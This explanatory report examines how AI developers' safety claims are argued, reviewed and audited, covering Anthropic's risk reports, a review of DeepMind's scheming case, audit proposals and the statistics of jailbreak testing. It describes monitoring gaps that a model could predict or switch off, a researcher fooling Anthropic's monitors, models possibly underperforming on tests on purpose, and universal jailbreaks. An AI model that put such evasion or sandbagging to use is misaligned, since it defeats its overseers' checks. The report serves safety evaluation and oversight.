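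Anthropic also showed that it could repair its filters quickly. It trained a new filter on variations of known attacks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the filter took less than an hour, though deploying it could take days.

From this evidence, Anthropic concluded that good public jailbreaks would be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most about 36 to 73 days a year. It did not show how it derived the figure.

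Whether that is safe depends most on whether a novice needs steady help over a long period. If he does, losing access for most of the month would hold him back badly, but if he can save up his questions, three to six days of access a month might be enough. Anthropic accepted that someone might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without AI, but provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. It based this decision on advice from experts, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and kept the details of its threat models private. The public can therefore see good evidence that jailbreaking was hard, but very little evidence that a novice needs steady help.

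The estimate of one day in five to ten is still among the most useful statements in the report, because someone could check it by counting the days. Anthropic also promised to investigate and correct, within thirty days, any change that might materially weaken its argument. Unlike the developer in the example case, it set no numerical limit that would trigger a response.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

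Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is structured much more like a formal safety case, at least for misalignment. It divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in most situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that would appear only in some. The risk from each kind is the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm the mitigations would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the eight claims used in this calculation.

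| | Claim | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are "unlikely" to have strong abilities to evade oversight on purpose | In tests, models were poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is "low" | In known cases, models seemed to be pursuing their assigned tasks |
| 3 | Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" | Anthropic saw none in earlier models with similar training |
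| 4 | Expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some situations is "low", with less confidence | Similar to claim 3, plus the limits of current models' abilities |
| 5 | Mitigations are "likely" to prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | A model would need many attempts, and monitoring would catch one |
| 6 | Mitigations are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from pervasive misalignment | Mostly the same monitoring |
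| 7 | The list of threats is sufficient | Anthropic examined eight routes to catastrophe |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone creates deliberately is "low" | It would be hard to hide, and few people would have a motive |

Claim 1 is the most important, because Anthropic states that several other claims would fail if it were false. The company infers from the absence of warning signs that serious misalignment is unlikely, which works only if a misaligned model could not hide the signs. Its evidence comes largely from tests, where a model with strong covert abilities might deliberately perform badly. Anthropic says it worries about being wrong. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but has little faith in the evidence Anthropic presents.

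Claim 5 depends on Anthropic's monitoring of how its own staff use the models. For the most common coding tools, one of its monitors checks a quarter of the exchanges in which the model might do something with serious effects. If a model made ten harmful attempts at random, this monitor would have about a 94% chance of reading at least one. If the model could tell which exchanges went unread, the chance could fall to zero. Anthropic admits that a model could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off. When asked to guess the system's main weaknesses, its models did not mention these.

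A monitor also has to recognise misbehaviour in what it reads. Anthropic uses a second stage that cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. But according to Mowshowitz, this stage also removed most of the genuine alarms in two of the cases Anthropic measured. Staff then review about fifty sessions a week by hand. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, since it had failed to notice that models had unintended internet access in more than 141,000 test runs.

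The hedged wording becomes vaguer when Anthropic multiplies one claim by another. If "very unlikely" in claim 3 means one in a thousand, and "somewhat likely" in claim 6 means that mitigations work 70% of the time, the chance of a catastrophe from pervasive misalignment is 0.03%. If the same words mean one in twenty and 55%, the chance is 2.25%, 75 times as high.

The overall rating did not follow from the argument either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The caution was sensible, but it suggests that Anthropic's managers did not fully trust their own safety case. Mowshowitz points out that claim 8 already rates one part of the risk as "low", so the overall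 rating could hardly have been lower.

Redactions make parts of the reasoning harder to follow. In an April risk report on the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had removed text that might increase the risk of misuse or might reveal more commercially sensitive information than the public benefit justified. Anthropic's technical staff and some outside reviewers could see the missing text, and the company asked reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. In its February report, Anthropic had removed a whole appendix, including the title, so readers could not tell which step of the reasoning it supported. In the August report, it withheld the figures on the pace of AI research that METR later used.

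But the evidence missing from a weak argument is not always in the redacted passages. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February report, drew on five passages that the public could not see and on answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

### When the author wants the case to succeed

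A company that has spent months building a model has a reason to find the argument for releasing it convincing. Its staff may overlook a weak step, and its lawyers may prefer wording that nobody can prove wrong.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports what outside reviewers found in an argument that Google DeepMind published in 2025. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The first premise was that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic understanding of its own situation to do such harm. The second was that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of the two.

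Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. The argument did not define "severe harm" or specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It covered "internal deployment", which might have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

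The reviewers' most damaging finding concerned the first premise, in which Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph supporting this, and cited two historical cases against it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released bad code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with privileged access made a change without any stealth, and the usual checks failed to stop it.

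The second case is weaker than it looks, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's failure passed that threshold, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. Both were accidents, and a company may find it easier to recover from an accident than from an attacker who keeps interfering. Even so, a single accepted change can do enormous damage, which Google DeepMind's argument did not address.

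On the second premise, the reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. They also noted that Google DeepMind had not ruled out the possibility that the model had deliberately underperformed.

The review also had limitations. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias, and some had never worked on a safety case before. They judged the argument by the standard for a deployment decision, although it may not have been meant to support one.

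The review also supplies the best reply to the objection about biased authors. Author bias is a problem for every kind of model card, but a full case at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. Barrett and colleagues praised Google DeepMind for stating its argument, and some of the argument's possible flaws, unusually clearly. If the company had written only that it had found no evidence of dangerous scheming, the reviewers would have had no premise to test against CrowdStrike.

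Time is a more serious obstacle. One round of review took about four months of full-time work, and the company had not yet replied. A developer that releases a new model every few months would have released another before the reviewers finished. It could reduce the delay by having outsiders review the parts of its case that rarely change, such as the threat model, long before launch.

### Uncertain wording and missing threats

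Anthropic has a fair reason for using phrases such as "somewhat likely", because any precise figure for the odds of sabotage would be made up. The 18 deaths in Larch's table, for example, looked exact but depended on a guess about ten strangers. But a company could publish the range it means by each phrase without pretending to be precise. It could also predict figures for things people can count, as Anthropic did for how often jailbreaks would be available, and later report how the predictions turned out.

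A threat that the argument leaves out is harder to deal with, because every step can still be sound. Anthropic's May 2025 list of seven routes to biological misuse did not include the contractors who chat with its models. In August 2026 the company disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off for those chats from May 2025 to April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported. Anthropic had promised in the 2025 report to keep checking that its safeguards worked consistently across its products. Either the checks missed the contractors' chats or the company did not count them as a product.

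The eight routes in the August report raise the same worry. Mowshowitz argues that a company that lists eight threats and prepares for each has shown only that it can handle threats it has already thought of. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had built its defences first and then tested them against routes someone else had chosen.

Barrett and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that reviewers work out for themselves how a system could cause harm before they read the developer's list, and then compare the two. They also recommend that reviewers write "counter-cases", structured arguments that the system is not safe enough. Neither method guarantees that anyone will think of the contractors. But when a developer claims that its list of threats is sufficient, as Anthropic does in claim 7, a critic can refute the claim by finding one serious omission.

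## The view that independent auditors should check private evidence

An independent auditor would examine a developer's private evidence, compare it with the developer's claims and publish a conclusion. Critics who have only the published argument will miss some things. For example, readers of Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report could not have learned from it that the company's biological-weapons filters were off for its contractors' chats. An auditor with the right to demand a list of every place the model ran might have noticed.

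Much of the decisive evidence has to stay private. Besides Larch's test questions, this includes the logs that would show whether its filter was running, because they contain customers' conversations. Investors similarly never see a company's bank records, so they rely on an accounting firm that has seen them and signs an opinion on the company's accounts.

Even expert readers cannot check some of a model card's claims without access to private evidence. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, studied Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alongside four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or private methods,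 and others need very large computing budgets or settings that the public programming interface doesn't offer. CAISS found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

That finding is about tests of ability, so it does not show that Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than the company claims. Outsiders can test some safeguards more easily than they can repeat a benchmark, since anyone with an account can attack a filter. But CAISS also criticised a mitigation that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without users' knowledge. An outsider who scored lower than Anthropic on such a task might not know whether Anthropic's figure was too high or the mitigation had lowered the outsider's own score.

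CAISS based its other safety complaints on a close reading of the card. Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Anthropic disclosed these results, but CAISS thought it had buried them under a reassuring headline. An auditor writing the summary could have put them first.

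### What auditors would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a detailed plan under which auditors would check a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms such as emotional dependence that arise from people's relationships with AI.

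They would audit the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can be misleading. For example, Larch's main app might be well protected while a version it built for one customer is not. Larch might loosen a filter a week after the auditors leave. A model that behaves safely in a chat might cause harm once Larch connects it to other software. A thief might also steal the weights from a badly guarded server.

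Auditors would therefore look at the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware records are useful because a large amount of unexplained computing could mean the company has trained a model it hasn't disclosed.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of this work under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and that one institution should not hold all the power to check AI companies. A new body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their credentials. It would be modeled on the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

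### Four levels of assurance

The plan has four "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs. At higher levels, auditors take less of what the company tells them on trust.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What a reader can believe | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditors found no glaring problems in that system | Practice may differ from the documents; the company may have hidden something |
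| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view inside the models; unredacted safety cases; staff interviews | The company did what it claims in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sustained concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything inside every model; authority to examine any decision | The company has no large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
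| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | The company is keeping to its commitments even if it has every reason to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors could attack Larch's filter and report how many usable answers they got, but they would have to take Larch's word that customers get the same filter. At AAL-2, they would check that the system they tested is the one on sale and repeat some of Larch's tests.

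The lower two levels are designed to catch mistakes and carelessness and are much less likely to catch fraud, so they offer little to a reader who suspects that a company is lying. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and they suggest it could one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

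### Protecting the secrets and the auditors' independence

Companies will not share files with auditors who might leak them. To reduce that risk, auditors could work on the company's premises or on laptops it monitors, and the company could split its most sensitive material between different auditors. Anthropic and the UK institute have also tested secure hardware that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, though so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count that against it, as financial auditors do.

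Private evidence could leak from an auditor. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An auditor that works with several developers is an attractive target because it may hold secrets from all of them.

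To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the companies they audit. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Audit firms would keep consulting separate from auditing, avoid relying on one client for much of their income, and never accept a fee that depends on the result. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditors would decide the conclusions.

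### What a card would print after an audit

A model card should tell readers enough about an audit to judge how far to rely on it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a checklist for this, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with experts. It covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

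The checklist covers only the circumstances of an audit, so a card also needs the findings and the auditor's conclusion. Here is what Larch might print after an audit by Pell, an invented firm.

| Item | Pell's entry in Larch's card |
|---|---|
| Auditors | Four Pell staff and two outside biosecurity specialists. None has worked for Larch. |
| Scope | The biology filter on Larch's app and programming interface, and the exemptions from it. We did not examine account monitoring, the resold version or theft of the weights. |
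| Method | Ten biology graduates repeated Larch's attack test for forty hours each. We also regraded Larch's own results. |
| Access and period | 3 August to 30 October 2026. We could switch off each safeguard, read the filter's logs and interview staff. Larch withheld one customer's logs. |
| Selection and payment | Larch chose us from three bidders and paid a fixed fee of $1.1 million, about 6% of our yearly income. |
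| Control of publication | Larch could correct facts and redact trade secrets. It redacted one passage, which does not affect our findings. |
| Findings | Our best attacker got three usable answers, as Larch's did. The system we tested is the one on sale. |
| Exceptions | Larch reports that staff review the exempt institutes' accounts every week. In September they skipped two of the eleven. |
| Statement | "At AAL-2, and apart from this exception, we find Larch's account of its biology filter accurate." |
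| Valid until | Larch changes the model or the filter, or 30 April 2027, whichever comes first. |

Pell read the records and found that Larch's staff had skipped those reviews. Outside biologists could attack the filter for a year without learning this.

Reports have seldom included this information. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 from 0 to 2 on each item. The average was 1.25 for describing what was evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Thirteen of the reports came from developers writing about their own models, which partly explains the low scores, but all seven reports by outside organisations scored zero on selection and payment. None of the 20 reports explained what would make its results out of date.

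### What outsiders had checked by late 2026

Government institutes test some models before release. The UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found safety problems that developers fixed before launch, according to Brundage and colleagues. As of January, outside testers rarely got access more than a few weeks before a launch, and most could only send queries and read the answers. The two institutes sometimes got more access, such as to internal documents or versions of a model without safety training.

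*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote after its first year of testing, describes how the institute fits its work into the time available. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, staff spend another week or two on closer testing, and a full investigation with expert attackers can take several weeks. The institute thought the science was too young for it to certify that a system was safe.

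The public sees only part of the results. The UK institute publishes more than other government testers, but readers often depend on the developer's card, as with the Mythos 5 result that CAISS thought Anthropic had played down. Some cards mention outside testing without naming the testers, as Google DeepMind's often did.

METR's reviews, most of which concern Anthropic, are the closest thing to completed audits. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits, though METR staff are among their co-authors. METR again had the unredacted text for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. It found that Anthropic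 had generally presented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places.

METR went further in February and March 2026, when it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model to test the company's monitoring, which nobody could have done from outside the company. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR thought the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, as they can read much of a model's reasoning.

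The terms of METR's work changed during the autumn. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

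METR had much more access for two documents it published on 5 November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing text. In one of the documents, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, although it had doubts about the research threshold.

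The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR listed which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. Readers have to trust METR, which is how auditing is supposed to work, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another auditor might have reached a different conclusion, so a second team should also see evidence this ambiguous.

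These reviews mostly cover what models might do by themselves and how fast AI is speeding up research, with much less on misuse safeguards. Specialist firms test models for jailbreaks. But in January Brundage and colleagues found little outside work on whether a company's safeguards were sufficient against a clearly defined threat, so Pell's audit of Larch's filter would have been unusual.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

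A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Enron and the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in accounting scandals despite having auditors, and Brundage and colleagues treated these cases as warnings about audit firms that depend on a few large clients. A common rule in other fields treats a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. This rule would be hard to apply in AI, which has only a few leading developers. Instead, insurers could pay the auditors, or the money could come from a public fund or an industry-wide levy. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards such an arrangement by the end of 2026, but did not recommend a particular one because there was little evidence on which works best.

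METR avoids the problem of fees by taking no payment for its assessments, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It still depends on companies for access and for free use of their models, so a developer that disliked its conclusions could stop inviting it. METR lists fifteen model evaluations. It carried out twelve in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three, on Chinese models, without the developers' involvement.

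METR has nevertheless published conclusions critical of Anthropic, including that the company had not adequately supported its February argument about automated research. This is good evidence of METR's independence, but it doesn't show that a less established auditor would be as frank. It would help if someone other than management chose the auditor. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps appoint the company's board, can request an outside review of the risk reports. The trust had not done so when the August report came out, and Mowshowitz urged it to start with the next one.

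### Whether there are enough auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of leading models. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff. Many other experts work for the developers or own shares in them.

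Brundage and colleagues propose training academics, accrediting new auditors, and having large professional firms hire specialists as subcontractors. For security testing, auditors can draw on a mature industry. Brundage and colleagues estimate that auditing ten developers at AAL-2 once a year might cost little more than $10 million, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But if governments required audits before there were enough qualified people, the audits would probably be quick and shallow. Auditors may also avoid the most dangerous systems for fear of lawsuits, so the proposal includes limited legal protection for those who follow good practice.

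### What auditors would measure against

Pell can check whether Larch's best attacker got three usable answers, but it has no comparable way to check whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that companies' claims about mitigations are often too vague to verify. They would let auditors choose their own measures and have the new oversight body develop common standards. Evaluators have started with a standard called AEF-1, which covers matters such as their access and independence but does not set a limit on how often a safeguard may fail.

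The lack of a stated standard is harder to fix than the shortage of staff, because an auditor who invents the standard is no longer just checking the company's claim. METR could challenge Anthropic on its research threshold because Anthropic had put a number on it. Companies would have to state numerical goals for misuse safeguards before auditors could challenge them in the same way.

Standards can also become a box-ticking exercise, so Brundage and colleagues want the aims to stay fixed while the methods change, with some tests kept hidden from the company.

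### How long an audit stays true

A developer can change its model or filter the day after the auditors finish. METR's review of the August report covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, but it came out almost four months later, after the company had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

Brundage and colleagues would treat an audit's conclusion as valid only while its assumptions hold, as in the last line of Pell's entry. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor changes to filters and settings. METR now also prefers regular assessments of a whole company to a separate assessment of each model at launch. Regular assessments would suit risks from models that a company uses internally and may never launch. A customer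 who wants to know whether this week's filter works would still need the continuous checks, but the technology for them was immature when Brundage and colleagues published their plan.

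## What tests can show about misuse safeguards

Larch's and Pell's best attackers each got three usable answers out of sixty. But Larch's goal covers any attacker with a biology degree and six months, while the two companies tested thirty people for about a week each. The views differ on how far a result like this supports a goal like that. Simple arithmetic helps with the statistical part of this disagreement.

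### Fixed sets of harmful prompts

In the cheapest test, the developer gives the model a fixed list of dangerous requests, often combined with known jailbreaks, and counts the refusals. Because the list stays the same, the test is good for comparing versions of a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

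The failure rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement. But an attacker whose first jailbreak doesn't work can try another. If every try had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 59%, compared with more than 99% for Sol. OpenAI presents the figure as an improvement in the model's own refusals, and it also uses classifiers and account monitoring as further protection.

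A fixed list contains only known attacks. OpenAI also tests each new model against the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. This regression testing is worthwhile because a later change can undo an old fix. But once a developer has fixed every weakness on its list, a score near 100% mostly confirms that the fixes work.

An average over the whole list can also hide a decline in one area, so readers need a separate result for each kind of harm. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 handled long test conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but those about surveillance and influence operations worse. An average of these results might have shown no change.

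### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose Larch makes 300 attempts to break its filter and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 attempts, the limit is 1%. If one attempt in a hundred worked, Larch would still see 300 clean attempts about one time in twenty.

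At a success rate of 1%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Larch would need 30,000 attempts with no successes to lower the upper limit on the success rate to one in 10,000. If one of its 300 attempts had succeeded, the upper limit would have been about 1.6%.

Larch also has to count people rather than messages, because its goal is about attackers. Its twenty graduates may have sent 10,000 messages, but each person's messages reflect the same ideas and gaps in knowledge, so the sample size is twenty. None of the twenty got more than three answers, but up to 14% of similar attackers might. Adding Pell's ten graduates lowers that limit to just under 10%. The monitoring result is even less certain. Staff failed to close three of twenty accounts in time, and the true failure rate could be as high as 34%.

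The best attacker's score is also likely to rise as more people try. Suppose ten real attackers have the same skill and time as Larch's twenty graduates. Each of the thirty people is equally likely to do best, so there is a one-in-three chance that a real attacker does. That person could match or beat the graduates' record of three answers.

### Hours of red-teaming

In adaptive red-teaming, the attackers change their approach after each refusal, as a determined criminal would. The same arithmetic applies to the hours they spend. If a team finds universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, *T* hours without finding one put an upper limit of 3/*T* per hour on that rate. After 300 hours without a jailbreak, the rate could still be as high as one every hundred hours. At that rate, a hundred hobbyists who spent ten hours each would find about ten.

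In practice the rate is not steady, because people learn as they go. Anthropic's early bounties suggest how much this matters. In January 2025 the company reported on a bounty for a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. By the rule above, people like them would find a universal jailbreak at most once in 1,000 hours.

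But the average participant spent only about sixteen hours. In Anthropic's public challenge the next month, the four people who got through every question needed about fifty. The comparison is loose, since the filters and questions were different, but it suggests that 3,000 hours spread over many people can be weaker evidence than the total implies, because few of them may continue long enough for their attacks to start working.

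Another weakness of bounties is that the company doesn't control who takes part. Someone who finds a jailbreak may keep it or sell it elsewhere. A company knows how many hours a hired red team worked but may have to guess for an open bounty, so a lack of reports could mean that few people tried. Anthropic has since added automated attackers, which it judged in October 2026 to have matched its recent bounties. These can work for thousands of hours, but copies of one program tend to miss the same attacks, so their attempts are less independent than those of different people.

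The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In its first trends report, from late 2025, the institute said this time had risen from minutes to several hours across generations of models. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported these figures and the institute's finding that it could bypass every system it tested in some way. Protection also varied widely between systems.

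This measure is more informative than a clean result because it has no hidden upper limit. It also gives companies a baseline to improve on. If experts needed six hours on average, showing that new safeguards last ten times as long would take about 180 clean hours of testing by equally skilled people. Lasting several hours is a real improvement on lasting minutes, but an expert could still get past the safeguards in about a day's work.

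### What "no critical jailbreak" means

In its recent cards, Anthropic reports that its cyber red-teaming found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak in Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1. To turn that statement into a rate, a reader needs to know how many hours people spent searching and what counts as critical.

Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks when it made Fable 5 available again to all users. The scale has five levels, from "informational" to "critical", each several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can find it. Staff can raise the resulting level but cannot lower it.

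If the cards use this scale, Anthropic's statement does not rule out a "high" jailbreak, one level below critical. A jailbreak's rating can also change while the safeguards stay the same. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret may score zero for ease of discovery, then get the maximum score as soon as someone posts it online. The score for going beyond existing tools can fall as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The rating would have been serious before any other tool could find the flaw, but it would be zero today because every scanner detects it.

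This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. It can mislead as a measure of the safeguards, since the number of critical jailbreaks could fall only because rival products had caught up. A card could avoid this by also reporting how many jailbreaks testers found at each level and how long each took to find.

### One jailbreak for everybody

Suppose 200 people want dangerous help from a model, and each has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If they work alone, two of them succeed on average. But if the first person to find one posts it online and it keeps working, all 200 can use it. The chance that at least one person finds one is 87%, so the average number of successes rises from two to about 173.

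A red-team report that 99% of attackers failed would be correct whether or not attackers shared their discoveries, but it would be a good guide to the risk only if they didn't. The 3/*n* rule has the same problem because it assumes that attempts are independent, and a shared jailbreak makes later attackers far more likely to succeed.

A developer can limit the damage from a jailbreak by fixing it quickly. In its risk report, Anthropic treats publicly known universal jailbreaks as a separate threat and considers how available they are and how it fixes them. OpenAI has a 24-hour rapid-response programme for Astra. Both companies could make these efforts easier to judge by publishing the typical and longest times between the first report of a universal jailbreak and a working fix. If the longest time were three weeks, readers could consider what an attacker might do in that time.

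### When two safeguards fail together

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI wrote that no single safeguard is enough against determined misuse. Like other developers, it uses several layers. If refusal training misses 10% of dangerous requests and a filter also misses 10%, together they miss 1% only if their failures are independent. This means the filter has to work as well on the dangerous requests that got past refusal training as on the others.

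Suppose refusal training misses 10% of harmful requests. If a filter misses half of those, the two layers together miss 5%, and if it misses all of them, the total stays at 10%. The layers are likely to miss some of the same requests, because a developer may train both on the same examples and a request that seems innocent may get past both. Attackers will also search for requests that beat both. Account monitoring might be more independent, because it covers behaviour over weeks. But if staff review only the accounts that the filter has flagged, they will miss anyone the filter misses.

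The Frontier Model Forum says that testing each safeguard alone helps developers find its weaknesses, while testing them together shows how the whole system is likely to behave in use. Larch has done part of this testing. Its best attacker got fifty usable answers with no safeguards, nineteen with refusal training alone, and three with the filter added. The filter therefore let through about 16% of the answers that had got past refusal training.

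To see how much the layers overlap, Larch would also have to test the filter without refusal training. If the best attacker then got four answers out of fifty, the filter's overall miss rate would be 8%, half its miss rate for answers that had already got past refusal training. Larch therefore could not simply multiply the two layers' failure rates to get the combined rate.

### Rare harms and false alarms

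Suppose one request in a million is dangerous. A filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 million requests, the results would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless requests | About 100,000 | About 99.9 million |

Only about one in 1,050 flags is correct. OpenAI's image classifier card explains the same effect, but it is much stronger here because the harm is rarer.

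Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on what the company does with a flag. If it only blocks the flagged request, a typical user loses one harmless request in a thousand, which is a minor inconvenience. If it bans everyone the filter flags, almost all the people it bans will be innocent. Staff could check each flag first, but at five minutes each, that would take more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of one person's work.

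A card therefore needs both error rates. A filter that blocked every request would never miss a dangerous one, but nobody could use the product. A count of blocked requests is also not enough on its own. OpenAI reported that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. If both sets of safeguards had been applied to the same activity, the older ones could have blocked at most about a tenth of it. Otherwise, the amount of activity or the definition of "potentially harmful" must have changed. OpenAI acknowledged that the new safeguards could hinder harmless users, and it let them retry a blocked request on a weaker model. But the ratio alone does not show how much of the extra blocking affected those users.

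Anthropic has published a more useful figure, the share of FrontierBench, an ordinary test of ability, that triggered its safety classifiers. The share was 42% with Fable 5 and 5% with Opus 5. Mowshowitz pointed out that resistance to attack had changed little, and wondered why Anthropic could not make the same improvement to Fable. Part of the drop may come from a looser policy, because Anthropic let Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards restricted.

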